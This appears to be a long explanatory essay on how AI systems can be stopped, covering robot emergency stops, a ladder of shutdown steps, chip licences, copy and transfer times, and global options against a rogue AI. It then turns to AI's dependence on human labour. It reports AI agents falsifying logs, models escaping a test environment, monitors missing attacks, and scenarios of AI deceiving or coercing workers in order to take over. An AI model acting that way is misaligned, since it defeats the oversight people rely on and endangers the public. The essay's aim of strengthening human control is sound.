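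Robots in homes have nothing like the DMV's permit. Homes also have no lanes or traffic police, and Barez thinks British, American and European law is unprepared even for the question of who is to blame when a robot hurts someone. The Chinese plan is a step towards filling this gap. 周 and 张 write that each humanoid would have a unique code that nobody can alter, which could work like a car's number plate. Investigators could use the code to find the maker and the owner after an incident, but it doesn't stop the robot.

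People may also become less willing to use the control they have. California could ban Waymo from freeways with little disruption, because passengers could take another route or another car. Hospital staff would be much more reluctant to switch off the robots that lift patients if there were no longer enough nurses to do the lifting, even if the stop button still worked. If a fault appeared in every robot at once, staff would have to choose between keeping faulty robots running and leaving some patients without anyone to lift them.

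People can limit the injuries a robot causes by its own force if engineers build the stop outside the model's reach and find a safe state for the robot to stop in. Factory arms largely meet those conditions. Humanoids don't yet, and the standard that would tell their makers how to meet them is probably well over a year away. For harms that need little force, such as the wrong bottles in a bucket, the robot's body lets people see what it is doing and intervene, but only while somebody is watching. These measures don't stop a model that runs outside the robot.

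## Stopping AI that has no body

A model that runs outside a robot still needs chips, electricity and cooling, and it needs a network connection to act on anything beyond its own machine. People can cut off all of these, so robots are not the only AI systems that can be stopped physically. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". It is harder to know which cable to unplug, and to do it before the model is running somewhere else.

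### Who can cut what

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that whoever has technical control of a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) orders the options for stopping an AI system, with the bluntest last.

| Step | Who can take it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misbehaviour | Developer, or the firm running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody looks closely |
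| Disconnect it and withdraw its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach them |
| Make others cut the network | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection |
| Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | The building has backup power, or the system uses computers abroad |

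Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give a system access to accounts. Revoking them can stop a single agent without disrupting other users, whereas cutting the power stops everything in the building.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which cutting the power would be useful. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs. The developer can't shut it down, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Nobody has a full list of the credentials the agent has created for itself. But the computers are in a known building and would stop if their power were cut.

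Even then, officials might not be able to stop it quickly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the United States could lawfully cut the power at short notice. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Backup power doesn't stop an operator from walking in and switching off the servers, so the operator's cooperation matters more than the utility's.

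Several of the gentler measures were in use by late 2026. OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking credentials.

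These measures, including an emergency switch, depend on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed half of the 40 every time.

Governments have mostly worked on who may order a shutdown. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency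 order could be fined $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models that a company has not yet offered to anyone else.

A November announcement from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies develop verified ways to carry one out. In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

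Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Even a company with a perfect switch may hesitate to use it, because its customers would lose the service while its competitors kept operating. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using one.

### Chips that need permission to run

All the switches on the ladder require people to know where a system is running or which accounts it uses. A licence built into the chip would remove that requirement. The authorities would turn the chip off by no longer sending it permission to stay on, rather than by sending an "off" signal.

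Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the signal should work this way round because nobody can reliably send a message to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. His design puts thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, each controlling some essential operation. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who returns a digital signature valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance, and the block stops doing its part of the work when none is left.

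Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that requiring a licence for all use of a chip in effect creates a remote off-switch. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which an unlicensed chip would keep working at reduced capacity.

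Designers have to choose how long a licence lasts. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each chip should need a message every minute. That would stop a runaway system quickly, but a two-minute network fault would stop every legitimate system that relied on the same signal. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a fault but lets a runaway system keep computing for days after the authoriser decides to stop it. An attacker who stole the authoriser's signing keys could license chips indefinitely, so Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence.

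Nobody can use such a switch yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the strongest controls are the least mature. On-chip metering, which includes Petrie's design, still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have it. If companies had started in 2026, the switch would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034, and older chips would still run without permission. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

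The Chip Security Act, the chip bill closest to passing in the United States, would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't, according to the text quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Congress was negotiating it in November as part of the annual defence bill. An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's supporters that it was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Tracking chips would help people find a runaway AI system, but it wouldn't stop one.

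### Immortal software and mortal computation

Chip licences are attractive because software is easy to move. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls a digital model "immortal" because the same model can run on different hardware. If a fire destroys the computer, people can load a saved copy onto another one.

Hinton contrasts this with computation that uses the quirks of one device. Two analog chips from the same factory differ slightly, so a model that has learned to use the quirks of one may fail on the other. When the device breaks, the model is lost. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", and the brain works in much the same way. According to *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024), a short account of one of his talks, mortal computation could use much less energy than digital computation but would be less powerful.

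The distinction between mortal and digital systems is not the same as the one between robots and software. A mortal system might be a box on a desk, with no arms or wheels, and smashing the box would still end it. Smashing a humanoid robot that runs a digital model does nothing to a copy of the file elsewhere. Being bound to one body is therefore what contains a system, and merely being physical isn't enough.

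Mortality wouldn't contain a system perfectly, because somebody could train a second device to imitate the first. But that takes far longer than copying a file, so people would have more chances to interrupt it. The greater problem is that developers have strong reasons to keep models immortal. They can train an immortal model once and run it for millions of customers, which they couldn't do if every chip had to learn from scratch.

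Copying a digital model can be quick. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or just over 13 minutes. If the first sign of trouble is the start of the transfer, a team that has 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm may act too late. A court certainly will.

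Operators can slow the transfer by limiting outgoing traffic. At one megabit per second, the same file would take 93 days, while the model could still send out thousands of words a second. This is an inexpensive way to keep a digital model in its building, provided the model can't change the limit or find another way out. Such software boundaries do fail. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

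A copy also needs somewhere to run. The essay *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* argues that a site drawing hundreds of megawatts can't move the way software, people and money can, because it needs land, transformers, cooling and permits. But Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a copy could run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot.

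Both points are right, as a rough calculation shows. The terabyte model would fit in the memory of two standard servers with eight H100s each, which together draw about 20 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt data centre could power 5,000 such pairs. Closing the large sites would therefore leave a runaway system with far fewer copies and much less capacity to do work, but it might not remove every copy. This would badly disrupt a harmful plan that needs thousands of agents working at once, but one that a single agent could carry out slowly might continue.

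### An AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States could do if a catastrophic AI had already spread worldwide. He considers three measures one country might take alone and at short notice, and finds all three costly or unreliable.

The most violent option for stopping an AI that has no body is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and destroy the components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded in the same way. Each explosion delivers a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of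 Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

The power grid is more exposed than the computers, so an attack might leave people without electricity while the AI restored itself from backups in a shielded building. The attack would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons.

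Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do completely. Governments could interfere with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. Vermeer doubts that these measures would fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes and many owners in different countries. A shutdown would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but would also interrupt essential services and the defenders' own communications.

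Vermeer's remaining option is specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through networks and compete with the rogue system for computing power, while "hunter/killer" programs would seek it out and attack it. If this worked, it would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but it is speculative, and the defenders might lose control of these programs.

Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most, because existing tools are unlikely to work reliably once an AI has spread this far. He leaves out local measures such as cutting a data centre's power, so his findings don't count against using those early. He also assumes the AI can survive without people to maintain its machines, which would make it much harder to stop.

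*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Many participants thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had spread so widely. They also wanted different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself, so working out the cause could use up time they didn't have. The scenario assumed from the start that the AI had spread widely, so the exercise provides no evidence about how likely that is.

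### Robots, software and robots run from a data centre

The table compares a robot that runs its model on board with a software-only system whose model can be copied.

| | Robot | Software-only system |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Each body takes a factory to build | A new copy takes minutes if suitable chips are free |
| Location | One place at a time | One data centre or many, perhaps unknown |
| Speed | Walking or driving pace | Reaches another country in under a second |
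| Visibility | Anyone nearby can see it | Logs, network traffic and bills reveal it, if somebody checks |
| Who holds the switch | People at the scene, the owner, sometimes a regulator | Developer, cloud provider, data-centre operator |
| Cost of stopping | One machine's work, and perhaps a dangerous fall | Anything from one task to every service in a building |

Robots run from a data centre combine features of both columns. Suppose a company has 10,000 humanoid robots in warehouses and hospitals, all controlled by one model. A worker sees one behaving dangerously and presses its emergency stop. That protects the people around it, but the model still controls the other 9,999.

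If the company switches off the model instead, every robot in the fleet loses its controller at the same time. As with Waymo's cars, this is useful if they all share a dangerous fault. But if 2% of the robots are lifting a patient or holding something heavy at that moment, 200 of them need a safe way to finish. The independent computer that handles each robot's emergency stop must therefore be able to put down a load as well as lower the body. An ordinary network failure would require the same ability, so the company has a reason to provide it even if it never expects to switch off the model.

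If every robot has its own credentials, the company can stop some robots without stopping them all. For example, it can cut the model's access to the robots in one building, or to those that aren't holding anything. Control of the credentials then matters a great deal, because an attacker who obtained them could command 10,000 robots without touching any of them. A model that had copied itself elsewhere could do the same if it had taken the credentials with it.

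A robot that also has a model on board presents the opposite problem. It can keep working when the connection fails, which its owner wants, but this also means that switching off the data centre won't stop it. Its owner needs a stop control on the robot's body as well as one for the server.

The extra controls available for robots, such as fences, force limits and emergency stops, all act on the body. They work even if the model has copies elsewhere, but they prevent only what that body would have done.

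The ways to stop a robot through its computing or the organisation behind it also apply to software. Both need powered chips, most systems of either kind use a network and credentials, and a government can give orders to the owner of either. Chip licences, if anyone builds them, would also cover both.

Once a model can copy itself to other machines, switching off its original machine, closing the building or cutting the power no longer stops it, because each of these affects only one place. The developer's own shutdown command also fails if the copies run on computers the developer doesn't control. Banks, cloud companies and robot owners can still block the credentials they know about. Withholding chip licences could also stop copies in unknown places, but only if their chips have a lock that requires a licence.

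## Dependence on human labour

A model whose copies nobody could find or switch off would still depend on human labour. Power stations need operators, mines need miners, chip factories need engineers, and all of them need people to make repairs. If everyone who does this work died, the computers running the model would soon stop. So an AI system that has to keep running to achieve its goals has a reason not to wipe out humanity, even if those goals give no weight to human welfare.

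Dependence on human labour looks more like a safety property than most physical limits do, because it would prevent a specific harm, human extinction, through a specific mechanism. Its value depends on how long AI will need human labour and on what a system could do to people in the meantime.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who forecasts AI progress, defined when AI would no longer depend on human labour. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The population includes its chips, power plants, factories and robots as well as the software.

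Meeting the definition would require robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house the chips. More efficient code might allow extra copies of the AI systems at first, but further growth would mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building new power stations. Over centuries, the systems would also have to cope with pollution, scarce materials and geomagnetic storms.

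An AI population would not yet be self-sufficient if it could run power stations but people still ran them. Cotra doubted that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate. She thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later set out three milestones for any industry. At "adequacy", machines can barely produce something without people. No major industry has reached this point. Tractors, for example, have multiplied what farmers can grow but would stand idle without them. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Self-sufficiency requires only adequacy, but requires it in everything from mining to chipmaking.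 Cotra expects AI research to pass all three milestones before AI production does, and expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need.

### Ten years or fifty

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave estimates for self-sufficient AI that were decades apart. Cotra kept her earlier estimate of ten years. Lee put the chance of it arriving within twenty years below 10%. His median was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

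Lee has written about robots for years and has learned to expect delays. Six years before the debate, he watched a company called Starship deliver lunches with a wheeled robot that drove at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he thought such robots would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, although he knows of no technical breakthrough they lacked.

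Much of the disagreement is about whether humanoid robots are limited more by their bodies or by how they are controlled. Lee thinks their hands are nowhere near good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, though people find it hard. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as driverless cars add radar and lasers to their cameras. Cotra suspects that control is the greater problem. Project Fetch supports her view, since a researcher got a robot dog to fetch a ball when Claude couldn't, but a robot dog has no hands. Cotra said she would want to find out whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million.

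Better control wouldn't solve the problem of wear. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. He compares this with flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in many ways but still can't build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

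Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work for profit, and that more intelligent systems could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Her first reply seems strong because, unlike in Lee's scenario, real automation would happen while the workers were still there to learn from.

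The size of the profit is less clear. Lee notes that a chip factory without workers saves their wages but may not run any faster. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that rare expertise, rather than manual labour, is in short supply.

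Lee forecasts that cheap specialised machines will do 95 to 99% of most jobs, with a person to carry the parts over or fix the machine. The last few per cent of the work is scattered around the world, in crawl spaces, up telephone poles and at a mine in Chile, so people have to be there too. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She can imagine the number falling to thousands while millions of robots do the rest, but he can't.

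### Humanoids in 2026

Both of them said they would watch how many humanoids companies make. Market researchers' counts differ, but all show fast growth. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) puts 2025 shipments at about 13,000, while CGTN (2026) reports a rival estimate of about 18,000. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and gives a projection of 60,000 for the full year. Counterpoint Research's *Humanoid robot shipments up 300%* credits the market leader, AgiBot, with roughly 9,700 robots and a 43% share in the same six months, which implies a total of about 22,500.

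Estimates of how humanoid robots are used differ. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, but Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that over 60% went to entertainment, performance, research and data production. A robot that dances at a shop opening might count as commercial in one survey and as entertainment in the other. If Counterpoint's breakdown is right, most humanoids are not yet replacing factory workers.

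The robots' abilities have improved. One has put away a watering can for Google DeepMind, and others ran a half marathon in Beijing in the spring, which IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) said showed significant advances over the year before. But running is the kind of movement Lee considers easy, and none of these figures measures how long a robot works before it breaks, which matters more to his argument than how many are shipped.

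Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. Some arithmetic shows why that is plausible. If manufacturers make 10,000 robots in the first year and double output every year, the total they have made after t years is

10,000 × (2^t − 1)

which reaches 100 million after about 13 years. Starting from the 60,000 projected for 2026, it would take just under 11. IDC's forecast of more than 510,000 robots by 2030 assumes growth of nearly 95% a year, which is close to doubling. Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AgiBot took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) reports a more cautious forecast of nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035. If sales rose smoothly to that level from 13,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made only about six million robots by the end of 2035.

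So far this assumes that no robot ever wears out. If each one works for L years, the number working after t years is

10,000 × 2^t × (1 − 2^(−L))

| Working life | Years until 100 million are working | Replacements per year to keep 100 million working |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 13.3 | None |
| 5 years | 13.3 | 20 million |
| 1 year | 14.3 | 100 million |
| 3 months | 15.9 | 400 million |
| 1 week | 19.5 | 5.2 billion |

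A short robot lifetime delays the date only slightly, because a few more doublings make up for it. The problem is the replacement rate, shown in the last column. If robots lasted a week, factories would have to build about fifty times as many machines a year as the world's car industry just to keep the number of robots constant. Output would stop doubling long before it reached that level. Repairs would reduce the burden, since a robot with a worn elbow motor needs only a new motor, but people or machines would have to do the repairs.

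### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that industry as a whole could eventually grow very fast. In the past, machines always needed workers, so each additional machine added less output. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, that limit would disappear. Factories could make the robots that build more factories, along with the chips that control them.

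In one toy example, an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of all factories are doing so. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. A two-year build time is close to what builders manage now. A new power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years, excluding permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

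Robots might also pay for themselves quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a $100,000 robot that works almost around the clock, so it does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. That work is worth $250,000 a year, or $225,000 after subtracting perhaps $25,000 for power, computing and wear. The robot would earn back its price in just over five months, and its owner could then buy another.

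Lee's worry about durability can be added to this calculation. A $100,000 robot that does the work of five people but wears out after three months earns about $56,000, so it never repays its cost. One that does only one person's work earns $25,000 a year after costs and has to last four years. Robots would repay their cost sooner if they became cheaper. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total ever made. If robot prices fell at the same rate, increasing the total made from 100,000 to 100 million would cut the price from $100,000 to about $11,000, and a robot that did the work of five people would then repay its cost in under three weeks. But prices would fall this way only if people kept buying robots while they were still expensive and fragile.

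Another reason for doubt is that a job that pays $50,000 today will be worth less than that to a robot's owner once millions of robots compete for it. Industry also grows only as fast as its slowest necessary part, as in the hundred-day research project, so one hard-to-automate task in mining or power-line repair could hold back everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the start would be gradual because people would have to help build the first robots, though they expect AI to design the machines and manage the builders.

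They are less worried about raw materials. Getting a hundred times today's energy from solar panels would take roughly 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known reserves and estimated resources. They say engineers could extract copper from poorer rock or use a substitute. Even if neither worked, the shortage would come long after the first 100 million robots.

One estimate of the fastest possible growth comes from biology. Fruit flies have brains, legs and digestion, and in ideal conditions they double their total mass in less than a week. This proves that small self-copying machines are physically possible, but not that anyone can design one. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might design one, with people and robots doing the laboratory work, and so become self-sufficient without large numbers of humanoid robots. Lee expects that such a different technology could take decades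 to develop.

### Needing people and ruling them

As long as AI needs human labour, a system that plans ahead has a reason to keep people alive, but no comparable reason to let them govern themselves. Plantation owners in the American South kept people enslaved while depending on their work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. They could also use that time to become self-sufficient by deceiving or coercing the people who build things for them.

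*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive and even prosper but have lost all real influence over the future and cannot regain it. As long as AI depends on human labour, that dependence is evidence against extinction, but it has little bearing on permanent disempowerment.

Even the protection against extinction has gaps. Tens of millions of people are less than 1% of humanity. The number a system would need is certainly higher, because chip engineers need farmers and doctors, but it could need a great many people and still have no use for most of the rest. Dependence on human labour also restrains only a system that plans ahead and has a stake in its own future. It doesn't restrain a system that miscalculates, one that will soon complete its goal, or a person who uses AI to kill and doesn't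 care what happens to the computers. The protection therefore doesn't hold for every goal a system might have.

People are also coming to depend on AI, which can make it hard to switch off, as with the robots that lift hospital patients. If people and AI need each other, whichever can last longer without the other has the advantage.

### Software that hires people

Workers can refuse to serve an AI system only if they know they are serving one. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes a website where AI agents openly hire people. RentAHuman, which opened on 1 February 2026, lets an agent search a directory of people by location, skill and hourly rate, then book someone directly or post a job. The worker uploads a photograph as proof, the agent checks it, and the site releases the payment.

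Becher counted more than 590,000 sign-ups in March, and by December RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised over 787,000 profiles under the slogan "Give your AI a body". Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements in February, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. It also described an AI agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

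There was much less work than this suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 live jobs on the site on 20 February, although the home page claimed 12,049. The paper concluded that the larger figure was probably the total number of workers requested in all past advertisements. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 980 listings at the end of May, and just over half of the records in that search had already been cancelled.

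Estimates of completed jobs conflict. One of the founders told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500. But Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, in which a researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data in February and found no bookings on any profile. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and reports the investigation second-hand, so its account needs some caution, but the site's December page still gave no figure for completed jobs. A WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

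Few of the customers were clearly AI, either. Among the 779 listings that asked someone to do a task, YeckehZaare found only 71 on RentAHuman with a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and they came from 19 account names. Nobody had verified the labels. Yet 31% of the 779 listings asked workers to prove their identity. Workers may therefore have to say who they are without being able to find out whether they are working for a person, a company or a program. The law doesn't help much, because no legal system recognises the AI that does the hiring as a person, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

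Software can still get people to work for it, even though demand for agents that buy physical services is currently low everywhere. WinFuture's *Airbnb, Uber und Co* (2026) reports that hardly anyone uses them for real bookings on Uber, DoorDash or Airbnb. But Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, found its staff through ordinary job advertisements, and any employer with money and a telephone can do the same without a special website.

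### The claim that AI needs no body

The 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI could be dangerous without a body, because AI systems could recruit human allies, earn money online and operate machines remotely. Its analogy is a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. The essay argues that we would be right to worry about them, so we should worry about AI without bodies too.

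As part of its case, the essay estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more modest point that a body is only one of several channels of influence.

This shows that software without a body can do physical harm, but AI would still depend on human labour. The comparison with another planet hides this dependence, because the people on that planet have their own farms and power stations beyond our reach, whereas an AI population runs on our electricity and on chips that our factories make. The essay acknowledges that being "virtual" would make things harder for AI, because people could unplug the servers, but predicts that a large population of AIs would find a way round this. Perhaps they would, but they would still need somebody to keep the power on, and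 their human helpers could reveal what they were doing, change their minds or be undercover police officers. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that experiments with tool-using models don't show that AI can reliably run critical infrastructure.

### How long the dependence lasts and who could use it

Cotra and Lee disagree less than their forecasts suggest about the fourth premise, that the limits will stay in place. Both see the dependence on human labour as temporary, but they disagree about whether removing it will take ten years or fifty. Robot makers, chip companies and AI developers all have good commercial reasons to remove it. Lee's doubts about durability seem to be the best corrective so far to copycat enthusiasm, because shipments have grown quickly but there is little public evidence that the robots last.

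The protection will also weaken well before it ends. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. In such a society, AI would still depend on people for physical work but no longer for expertise, so almost anyone could replace a worker who refused.

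The number of people a system needs matters for the fifth premise, that people control the limits. If a million people can do a job and a system needs 900,000 of them, it runs short once more than 10% refuse. If it needs only a thousand, more than 99.9% have to refuse, so a thousand people who are frightened, well paid or sympathetic can keep it running even if everyone else refuses. Cotra makes the same point about takeover, arguing that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be decisive.

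Some workers have more leverage than others. Grid workers could stop a data centre once its backup power ran out, but they would also cut off any hospitals and homes on the same supply. A strike at the chip factories would hurt almost nobody at first, but existing chips would keep working for years. In either case the workers would have to know what they were refusing to support, and trust that others would refuse too. Governments could make this easier by finding out how many people AI production needs and where they work, a survey Cotra says she would like to see. They could also require power stations and chip factories to keep people in certain jobs. But owners would then have to pay for workers they no longer needed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that countries that allowed full automation would soon outgrow those that didn't.
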